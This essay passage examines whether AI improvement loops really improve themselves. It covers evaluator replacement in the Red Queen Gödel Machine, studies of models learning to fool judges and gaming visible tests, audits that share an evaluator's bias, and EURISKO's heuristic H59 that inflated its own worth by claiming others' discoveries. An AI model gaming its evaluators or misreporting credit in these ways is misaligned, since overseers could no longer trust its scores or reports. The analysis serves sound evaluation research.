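If each measured score can be off by up to three percentage points, the new evaluator could be almost six points worse than the one it replaces. For example, an evaluator with a true score of 80 per cent might be measured at 77 and replaced by one with a true score of 74.1 that is measured at 77.1.

The guarantee covers only the labelled items. An evaluator may agree with human decisions on old papers and still misjudge a new kind of paper that the system has learned to write. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift when the labels are poor, and that good labels limit them to the judgements in those labels. The system can write its own evaluators, but people still set the standard for them by choosing the labels.

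Iacob and colleagues try to go beyond the labels by adding a second objective. After a reviewer loses its place, the papers by AI that it had accepted go into a pool. The next choice of reviewer then uses the score

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is accuracy on labelled papers that deserve acceptance, p₋ is accuracy on those that deserve rejection, and r is the share of the pool that the reviewer rejects.

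This changes the standard for reviewers, because a reviewer now earns credit for rejecting papers that nobody has labelled as bad. The resulting reviewer accepted papers by people and by AI at similar rates, whereas a reviewer from the comparison system accepted papers by AI 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as those by people. But the new reviewer agreed with only 80 per cent of held-out human decisions, compared with 84 per cent for the reviewer it replaced and 88 per cent for the one from the comparison system. Iacob and colleagues regard the similar rates as a correction of bias, which assumes that the two groups of papers were equally good. Nobody checked that assumption.

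### Results on code, papers and proofs

The main comparison is with a version of the same search that keeps its evaluators fixed. The table gives the best result from each search, though the searches did not always use the same amount of computation.

| Test | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Who graded the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 held-out coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests |
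| Polyglot, 166 held-out coding tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests |
| Papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | Four automated reviewers, one from the Red Queen system |
| Average proof score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three automated graders, one from the Red Queen system |

DeepSWE consists of long software-engineering tasks. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and the best agents from both beat the same model in a standard harness, which passed 68.8 per cent of the tasks. The scores of 82.1 and 75.0 per cent correspond to 23 and 21 tasks passed, and each comes from a single search. On Polyglot the difference is three tasks. Tests graded the work in both cases, so the results don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but the samples are too small to establish that changing the evaluator helped.

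The DeepSWE search gives another reason for doubt. The loop replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it produced the winning coder. According to Iacob and colleagues, every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all patches, including those that failed their tests, and so gave the search almost no useful information. The last reviewer was much stricter. Among patches that it and an earlier reviewer both graded, it accepted 19 per cent of those that failed their tests, while the earlier reviewer accepted 85 per cent. It also accepted only 47 per cent of those that passed, compared with 89 per cent for the earlier reviewer.

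The winning coder's design therefore can't be due to the strict reviewer. The search may have benefited in another way, because 83 per cent of its accepted code edits changed both the coder and the reviewer, or code they shared. An edit that helped the reviewer read a project could also help the coder. This benefit would come from working on two related tasks, and a search could get it without letting the reviewer decide anything.

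The gain is much larger for papers, where acceptance rises from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent. Finding the best writer took 221.8 million tokens of search, about five times as many as finding the comparison writer. Extra computation explains little of the difference, because a Red Queen writer found with roughly the same amount of computation as the comparison writer reached 38.8 per cent. Without the system's own reviewer, the panel's average still rises from 25.7 per cent for the comparison writer to 43.7 per cent for the best Red Queen writer.

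The remaining reviewers are also language models. One accepted 5 per cent of the best writer's papers and another 86 per cent. The lenient one was the reviewer that had favoured AI-written papers over human-written ones. The panel's results show that the writer learned to produce papers that several models accept more often. People would have to read the papers to find out whether the science had improved.

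The evolved prover outscored a prover that people had designed for Olympiad problems only when the grading panel included the system's own grader, the Red Queen grader. With the full panel, the evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7 and the human-designed one scored 4.07. With only the other two graders, they were about even, at 4.03 and 4.08. The evolved prover still beat the prover from the fixed-evaluator search, which scored 3.60 with the same two graders.

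The Red Queen grader gave full marks to 60 per cent of the evolved prover's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40 and 45 per cent. All three gave full marks to 55 per cent of the human-built prover's proofs. The Red Queen grader's average score was about 0.9 points above the other graders' average for the prover that had evolved with it, and about 0.4 points above for the fixed-evaluator prover. Its higher marks may have been partly deserved, since it agreed with human grades on a separate test set more often than the other graders did, but no person graded the new proofs.

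A smaller experiment tested whether the prover's gains came from replacing evaluators. The evolved prover scored 3.60 with replacements (95 per cent interval 2.55 to 4.67) and 2.64 without them (1.74 to 3.55). The result favours replacement, but the intervals overlap considerably and the difference could be due to chance.

Iacob and colleagues repeated one experiment more often, running five searches with each method. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Five searches used the same walking task throughout, while the other five added wider obstacles at set points and gave the robot more credit for holding its direction. The researchers then tested the final agents on a different task, jumping. The average height was 0.306 metres for the searches with a fixed task and 0.365 metres for those with a changing task. All five searches with a changing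 task produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the other five. A simulator measured the height, not an AI judge. But people had planned the changes in advance, so the result supports changing the tasks during a search more than letting a system choose its own standard.

### Exploiting an evaluator

A model can learn to exploit a judge's errors even when the judge stays the same. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model to answer school mathematics problems, using the model's own judgements as the reward. The judge saw each problem and the proposed answer but not the correct answer, which Zhou used only to check the results.

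Over two rounds of training, the share of the model's answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 math test problems, averaged over three runs. The model's true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

Zhou graded the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge to find out whether the judge had become more lenient or the answers more convincing. On a smaller set of problems, the frozen copy accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers produced before training and 89 per cent of those produced after it, so the answers had become more convincing even to the original judge. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

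Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so low accuracy allows a larger gap. With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can reach 0.80, and Zhou observed a gap of 0.74. In a test where the model could write out its reasoning, accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. The experiment shows how badly a self-judging loop can fail when most answers are wrong, but not that every such loop fails this badly.

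The best remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge told only to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers, while one that had to commit first accepted 1.2 per cent. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent here. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that a program can compare exactly, so it would not work for a scientific paper, which has no single correct version.

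Tests written by people have similar weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, examined agents that repeatedly edited programs to improve their performance. The agents could see the results of one set of evaluations, while the researchers kept another set hidden. The visible score improved without any gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8 per cent of attempts at a set of algorithm-design problems.

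The share of runs that showed a visible gain without a hidden one rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, though in some the agent may have overfitted in the ordinary way or been lucky, rather than exploited a faulty test. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the rate by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the graphics-processor experiments, but it had no consistent effect on the algorithm problems and made the problem worse in some settings.

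A variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine also gained a perfect score without fixing the fault it was supposed to fix.

### Audits that share the evaluator's errors

An audit can mislead even on new tasks if its grader shares the evaluator's errors. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* derives the size of this distortion.

Let u be a system's true performance and b the evaluator's bias in its favour. Leaving out random noise, the development score is u + b. The audit's grader may share part of the bias, so the audit score is u + λb. If λ = 0, the grader shares none of the bias, and if λ = 1, it shares all of it. Subtracting the first system's audit score from the last system's gives

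audited gain = true gain + λ × (final bias − starting bias).

Suppose a language model, rather than a set of tests, reviews the coding agent's patches. At first the agent fixes 40 per cent of bugs, but the reviewer accepts 45 per cent of its patches, a bias of five points. The loop then keeps 12 changes. Together they raise true performance by three points, but each also adds one point to the bias by making bad patches a little more convincing. The agent now fixes 43 per cent of bugs, while the reviewer accepts 60 per cent of its patches, so the bias has grown to 17 points.

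| Share of bias in the audit (λ) | First audit score | Final audit score | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 51.5 | 9 points |
| 1 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 15 points |

With λ = 0.5, the gain measured by the audit is three times the true gain. Using 10,000 bugs would reduce the random noise, but the expected measured gain would still be nine points. The distortion comes from growth in the bias, since a constant bias would cancel when the scores are subtracted. A loop that selects changes by the evaluator's score will tend to favour changes that increase this bias.

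The formula assumes that both graders use the same scale and that the audit's remaining errors average zero. It also treats λ as a single number, which may not be accurate for real graders. If the audit's grader tends to penalize the features that the evaluator rewards, λ is negative and the audit understates the gain.

Choosing a grader from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ. Zhou had several other models grade the same mathematics answers, and the results allow a rough estimate of λ. True performance on wrong answers is zero, so any rise in their acceptance rate is a rise in bias. In one run, the model's own judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 25.5 percentage points after training. The rise was 8.8 points for a Llama model, 15.4 for a Gemma model and 19.7 for a larger model from the same family as the judge. Dividing these three rises by 25.5 gives λ values of about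 0.35, 0.60 and 0.77.

A panel of judges does not necessarily remove the shared bias. Zhou combined the model's own judge with the Llama and Gemma judges and accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 43.8 to 55.2 per cent, a larger increase than with the Llama judge alone. Training the model to satisfy the whole panel did not solve the problem either.

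The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator between epochs. It can compare its evaluators on fixed labels, but its papers and proofs have no such labels, so their scores from different epochs aren't directly comparable.

Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the evaluator's bias. For mathematics, an answer key will do. For papers, the closest equivalent is a group of experts with a measured rate of agreement. Iacob and colleagues did not show their system's papers to human reviewers, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent came from better papers and how much came from biases that the automated reviewers share.

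## Whether human control rules out self-improvement

People chose the labels that the Red Queen Gödel Machine's evaluators had to match, but nobody approved its changes individually. Other systems pause in every round until a person approves the latest change. A sceptic might say that a system that needs this approval isn't improving itself.

### Three kinds of control

People can control an improvement loop by setting its standard once at the start, by applying that standard in every round, or by approving each change before the loop keeps it. A loop can have any combination of the three. Here are four ways to run the coding agent:

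| Loop | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | Who decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The team, once | Tests | A line of code that keeps the higher scorer |
| Human grader | The team, once | An engineer who reads every patch | The same line of code |
| Human gatekeeper | The team, once | Tests | An engineer who can refuse the higher scorer |
| Goal set by a model | A language model | Tests | An engineer who can refuse the higher scorer |

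Removing one kind of control doesn't have to affect the others. If the team deletes the gatekeeper's approval step, the loop becomes automatic, but its goal and tests stay the same. An engineer who stops grading patches can still make the final decision on new versions. A person can also approve changes toward a goal that no person chose, as in the last row.

Approval can also add an unwritten standard. Suppose the engineer rejects a version that fixes 46 bugs because its code is unreadable. Readable code is then part of the goal, although the benchmark doesn't measure it. People also review changes at different times. Some approve a change before the loop uses it, while others let the loop run and later delete the changes they dislike. By then, the loop may have built further changes on the bad ones.

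### The argument from control

A system improves itself only if the improvement is its own doing. If people decide which changes are better and which are kept, the improvement seems to be their achievement, and the system only supplied the options.

This argument would also rule out ordinary cases of self-improvement in people. A student writes an essay every week, and a teacher grades it by criteria the student had no part in choosing. The student notices that essays with an outline get better marks and starts to outline every essay. Most people would say the student has improved their own writing, even though the teacher set and applied the standard. If the teacher must also approve each new working method before the student adopts it, the student has less freedom but still finds the methods and puts them into practice.

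When a farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk, the herd's yield rises over the generations, but nobody says that the herd improved itself. This would support the sceptic if the farmer's control were the reason, but nobody says that wild deer improved themselves either, and no human controls their breeding. They get faster over the generations because predators catch the slowest. In both cases, the animals didn't look for a way to improve. An improver that reads 60 failed attempts and proposes a rule about running tests has done some of the looking that the animals didn't do.

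The clearest test is to run the same agent twice from the same files, with the improver proposing the same edits in the same order. In one run, a script keeps every change that raises the score. In the other, an engineer applies the same rule by hand. After 20 rounds the two agents are identical, so any test, including a swap test, would give the same result for both. The sceptic has to say that only the first agent improved itself, although every edit came from the same improver and worked for the same reason.

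The sceptic could reply that history matters, since a perfect forgery looks like the original painting but a different person made it. The engineer, unlike the script, could also have broken the rule and refused a harmful edit. That ability matters for safety and for deciding who is responsible if something goes wrong. But it concerns what would have happened to a different edit, so it doesn't change where the edits that the agent kept came from.

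The argument does succeed against some loops. Suppose an improver makes 1,000 proposals, only one helps, and an engineer finds it by reading them all. The engineer has done most of the searching, and the loop resembles selective breeding. If 500 had helped, the engineer's choice would have mattered much less, since a random pick would have been a good change half the time. Replacing the approver's decisions with random ones would therefore show how much the approver contributes. The same test works on automatic evaluators, which may also do most of the searching and are usually written by people.

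### Counting people as part of the loop

Another reply is that the machine isn't doing everything, but the "self" includes the whole arrangement of people, models, tests and computers. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a working group that tried to agree on conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members had to ask whether the term still applies if people do some of the steps in making the next model while AI speeds up the rest. Conitzer comments that this "already seems true today".

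A self-improving system can coherently include the people who work on the machine, but defining it that way reveals very little about the machine itself. Engineers have long used computers to design the chips for faster computers. If the engineers count as part of the system, the chip industry has been improving itself for decades, and so has any science that uses its old instruments to build better ones. This doesn't show that a computer could design a chip alone. A laboratory where people have all the ideas and a model only tidies the code could be recursively self-improving in the same sense.

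A claim of self-improvement needs to state what counts as part of the system. If the system includes the engineer, the engineer's growing skill may explain why later rounds are more productive. If it includes only the agent and its harness, the engineer's contribution has to stay the same in any comparison between earlier and later improvers.

### Recursion and autonomy

Self-improvement can be recursive without being autonomous, because autonomy depends only on how much of the loop can run without people. If two runs make identical edits but one stops when the engineer is away, they differ only in autonomy.

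A system can also be highly autonomous without being recursive. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as its computing environment allowed. It did so after a single prompt with no instructions on how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the small model, it tried and tested a range of changes, apparently with some success. Conitzer did nothing beyond setting the goal. But the new model was far less capable than the system that trained it, and the work did not make that system better at training models. Conitzer says the trial illustrates that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but he does not present it as proof that AI can build a better successor.

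Autonomy still greatly affects the speed of improvement. If the coding agent works for an hour each round and the engineer then takes a day to approve the result, a round lasts 25 hours. Automatic approval would make the loop 25 times faster without changing the gain per round. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that recursive improvement could take many forms, including AI systems preparing better training data for their successors, but that its effects would arguably be largest if AI research were fully automated.

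### How EURISKO worked

From about 1976 to 1984, Lenat developed and closely supervised EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. It grew out of AM, his earlier program for exploring elementary mathematics. After AM's first 200 or so discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10, according to Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a profile based on an interview with Lenat. AM's initial heuristics were about sets and worked poorly for the numbers it had gone on to discover. Haase (1987) writes in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat's attempt to explain and fix such problems was unusual, because AI researchers tended to drop a project after showing a handful of examples.

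EURISKO was supposed to discover new heuristics as it needed them. The program stored each concept as a "unit", a record divided into labelled slots (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). One slot, called Worth, held a number up to 1,000 that rated how useful the concept had been. Heuristics were units too, so a heuristic that modified units could also modify heuristics.

In one case, a heuristic that Lenat calls H12 had worked many times, and EURISKO had another heuristic for generalising anything so successful. It therefore changed an AND to an OR in the quick test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent. This is structural recursion,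 because EURISKO kept a change to the way it made later changes.

EURISKO had less success with its own program code. Lenat had put the code that chose its tasks and heuristics into editable units so that the program could improve that code, but he reports that such edits always caused bugs. EURISKO did somewhat better with smaller pieces. After noticing that one function for comparing data was faster than another, it replaced the slower one with the faster one in parts of its own code. Most of these changes were useless or introduced errors, but a few helped.

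### The Traveller tournaments

The best-known test of EURISKO was a tournament for the war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and gave the program a starting fleet of 20 large ships. He then used a cursor to select games as the program's current topic.

EURISKO altered the fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, Lenat deleted the heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. The game's rules and Lenat set the standard, and the simulator applied it to some 10,000 battles without him. His control over which heuristics survived was mostly a veto, since the program had already been using the ones he deleted.

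Most players at the 1981 tournament brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed all the enemy's. The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

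The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes rather than principles of naval warfare. One rule, for example, reduced a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100 people aboard, still enough to run the ship. People had set the standard in more than 100 pages of rules, but EURISKO met it in ways they had not foreseen.

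### Who deserved the credit

Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he noticed the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

The starting fleet supports part of this account. It resembled the fleets most other players brought, and the game's designers had concluded from a computer model that about 20 huge ships were best. If Lenat described the work accurately, he could veto designs but did not come up with the winning idea. A contributor to an online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, thinks it more likely that Lenat himself won the tournament, using EURISKO for tedious simulations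 and calculations. That is a guess, but the 60/40 split is also only Lenat's estimate, since Johnson's account of the morning sessions comes from him.

Lenat reports neither a run of EURISKO without the morning deletions nor a run in which he used the battle simulator without EURISKO's heuristics. Both would have helped to settle the matter.

The second win is the best sign of recursion in the game. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament, which would not have been enough time for the program to find a winning fleet in 1981. By 1982 it had general heuristics from the first tournament. It used one of these, which recommended nearly extreme designs, to design a ship with almost no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. A retained discovery seems to have made the next search faster. But Lenat had also gained a year's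 experience, and the new rules may have been easier to exploit. A swap test would have run the 1981 and 1982 heuristics separately on the new rules for a week each, with Lenat giving both the same help or none.

### The heuristic that claimed credit

H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, soon had a Worth of almost 999. Lenat could not see why at first, but he eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

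Ordinary safeguards didn't help, because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed the safeguards too. Lenat put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This limited EURISKO's freedom to edit itself and gave a person more control over how it evaluated its heuristics. Before this repair, a heuristic that discovered nothing could get the highest scores, and later rounds would have relied on those scores. Yet the argument from control implies that EURISKO was closer to real self-improvement then.

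Another fault corrected itself. EURISKO once produced a heuristic that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and this heuristic was among the first the program eliminated.

### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat gave two explanations for the limits of these programs. In the 1983 paper he blamed how they stored their ideas. AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of code in LISP, a programming language in which many mathematical ideas take only a line or two, so a small change to one useful idea often produced another. Heuristics needed much more code, sometimes over a page for a single condition or action, and small changes to that much code almost always produced nonsense. He divided the code among many specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO began to find useful heuristics.

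The results were still uneven. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, blamed a lack of knowledge instead. He argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. He estimated that EURISKO knew about 10⁴ things, compared with 10⁹ for a six-year-old. He began Cyc in 1984 to supply that knowledge by hand, and expected it to be learning mostly on its own by about 1994.

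Neither explanation attributes the failure to human control. Lenat had allowed EURISKO to edit the code that controlled its own work, and it failed because it didn't understand programming well enough. With more autonomy, EURISKO would have lost the person who removed its errors, and it would still have had no better way to find new heuristics.

### Where recent authors place people

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes a pattern in which people are involved mainly at the beginning, taking a system from zero to one, and AI then takes it from one to many. Its main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents designed their successors within limits that people had set.

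Li and colleagues use the term "recursive self-design" for a process that meets four conditions. People or programs can inspect and modify the target system, an AI-driven process proposes the changes, feedback from an external task influences which versions are kept, and later rounds can start from those versions. A patch written by a person fails the second condition, but a person can choose the benchmark or approve a version without violating any of the four. These conditions are weaker than effective recursion because none of them requires a later version to be better at making improvements.

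*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at a food-delivery service that learns from its own failures, with people involved throughout. A separate, more powerful model from another company finds the failures and writes corrections. The customer-service model is then trained to answer, unaided, more like a copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction. A new version must match the deployed one in tests and do well in a trial with real customers, and a person then has to approve its release.

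Over five rounds, the share of the system's test conversations that inspection marked as failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent. The rate for GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace, was 4.60 per cent. Jiang and colleagues call their system self-improving because it learns from its own experience and acts as its own teacher, but they say it doesn't run without outside help. Much of that help comes from another AI system, so removing the people would still not make the model self-sufficient. Their experiments with different training methods also don't show whether a later version is a better teacher than an earlier one, which improver gain would require.

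The paper classifies the system as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people oversee an automatic process. That label fits if each corrected conversation that goes into training counts as an update, because nobody has to approve those individually. If an update means a new version of the model, the system looks more like one where people review each update, because a person has to approve every version that replaces another.

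Conitzer is more concerned that, as the work becomes harder to follow, people may let the process continue because the AI argues that continuing is safe. He compares them to a judge who decides on bail after a program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. An approver who accepts everything has no more effect on the loop than a script that always answers yes, even though the person could still refuse. A team could test its approvers by including some changes it knows are harmful and counting how many they reject.

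## AI laboratories where people decide what is kept

The improvement loop at a large AI laboratory is much longer than the coding agent's. Researchers and the laboratory's existing models write code, run experiments and propose changes to the recipe for training the next model, so together they are the improver. Benchmarks, automated reviewers and the researchers evaluate the proposals. People select the changes that go into the next training run. The resulting model retains those changes and joins the improver for the following round.

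A loop in which people decide what is kept can still be recursive. It has improver gain if the new model would help the laboratory gain more than the old model would from the same starting point. Laboratories now publish many figures on how much of their research AI does, but few of these are direct evidence of whether that condition is met.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, is a small example of a model helping to train its successors. Its language models edit programs that people have chosen, and some of the improved programs help to train Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve can also revise the instructions in its prompts, but it doesn't rewrite its own search code.

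Novikov and colleagues (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve. The user gives it a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve keeps past versions and their scores in a database and shows some of them to two Gemini models, a fast one that suggests many edits and a more powerful one that suggests fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs each edited program, starting with the tests that need the least compute, so that faulty versions are dropped before the more demanding tests begin. Promising versions join the database and can appear as examples in later prompts.

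This design works only where a program can score the answer, and running time is easy to score. One task was to speed up the kernels that multiply matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. These kernels cut large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, used half in the search and held back the rest to test the result.

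The new rule made the kernels 23 per cent faster on average than the engineers' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time, so a 1 per cent cut overall implies that these kernels took up only about 5 per cent of the training time. No improvement to them could therefore have cut the total by more than about 5 per cent.

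*From AGI to ASI* reports that AlphaEvolve also improved production chip circuits and found faster methods of multiplying matrices.

Whether a more efficient training run makes the next Gemini better at finding kernels depends on what Google does with the saved compute. It could train a more capable model or finish sooner. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop took months. They also found that AlphaEvolve did worse when it had only a small language model, so it should do better with a more capable Gemini. To measure the effect across generations, they would have to run AlphaEvolve with an older and a newer Gemini on the same kernel, with the same number of attempts.

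### How much of the code Claude writes

Anthropic's Claude models work alongside its staff in a much larger part of its research. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its tracing has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. Such differences have led to disputes before. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90 per cent claim. About seven months before it appeared, Anthropic's chief executive,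 Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would reach that share in three to six months.

Any count of lines of code credits whoever typed them. If an engineer works out why a training run is unstable, describes the fix in one paragraph and has Claude write 200 lines, Claude gets credit for all 200.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity, since it measures quantity and ignores quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what the figure implies, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. If research needs a fixed amount of other work for every line of code, faster coding can raise output only so far. Suppose that coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by

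1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s).

With s = 8 the result is 1.8, and even with instant coding it is only 2. So an eightfold rise in code means either that the other work has also become much faster or that engineers now write more code for each useful result. For instance, they might test many more ideas without a larger share of them turning out to be good.

The formula is a case of Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites. The company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. It has added an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewer is useful, but using it means that a Claude model now helps decide which of Claude's changes are merged.

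Staff estimates are another way to measure the effect. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to aspects of an earlier Anthropic survey, including its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Previous METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

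### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic also gives each model it releases the same program, which trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

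This figure comes closest of the company's figures to a swap test, because every model starts from the same program and must meet the same standard. A proper swap test would also give each model the same time and computation, but Anthropic's article doesn't state a budget. The size of the gain depends on how slow the starting program was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain came from code that specialists had already tuned.

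The result also covers only research in which someone else has set the goal and success is measured by time. In April 2026, Anthropic looked at a more open-ended problem by asking Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 per cent meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation.

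The agents designed all their experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. A laboratory choosing changes for its next model would need them to transfer.

Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a path that turned out to be a detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge favoured Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

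The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with scores of 64 and 20 per cent would win 42 per cent overall, but nobody has reported how common each kind is. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. However, the judge was also a Claude model and may share the preferences of the models it judged.

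### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish an index of how far it has automated its research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measures that other laboratories could publish too. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

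- AL0: AI plays no part in the task.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large portions of the task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI leads, and can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI does the whole task with no person involved.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

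The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 542 entries, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned its level.

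One Claude model rated the independence of others. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI and the lack of a standard method. If the evaluator overrates Claude's part by the same amount every time, the level will be wrong but the trend may still be right. The trend could also be wrong if newer models write more confident accounts of their own work.

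The index also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. Suppose AI "leads" a task once it does 80 per cent of the steps. If Claude went from 78 to 82 per cent of the steps on a quarter of all tasks, the index would rise by 25 points, though Claude would be doing only slightly more. A large change in what Claude could do within AL3 wouldn't change the 26 per cent figure.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check every action and pass about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Nobody could follow most of the agents' steps, so staff control the loop mainly through the goals they set and the results they accept.

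### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a target it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

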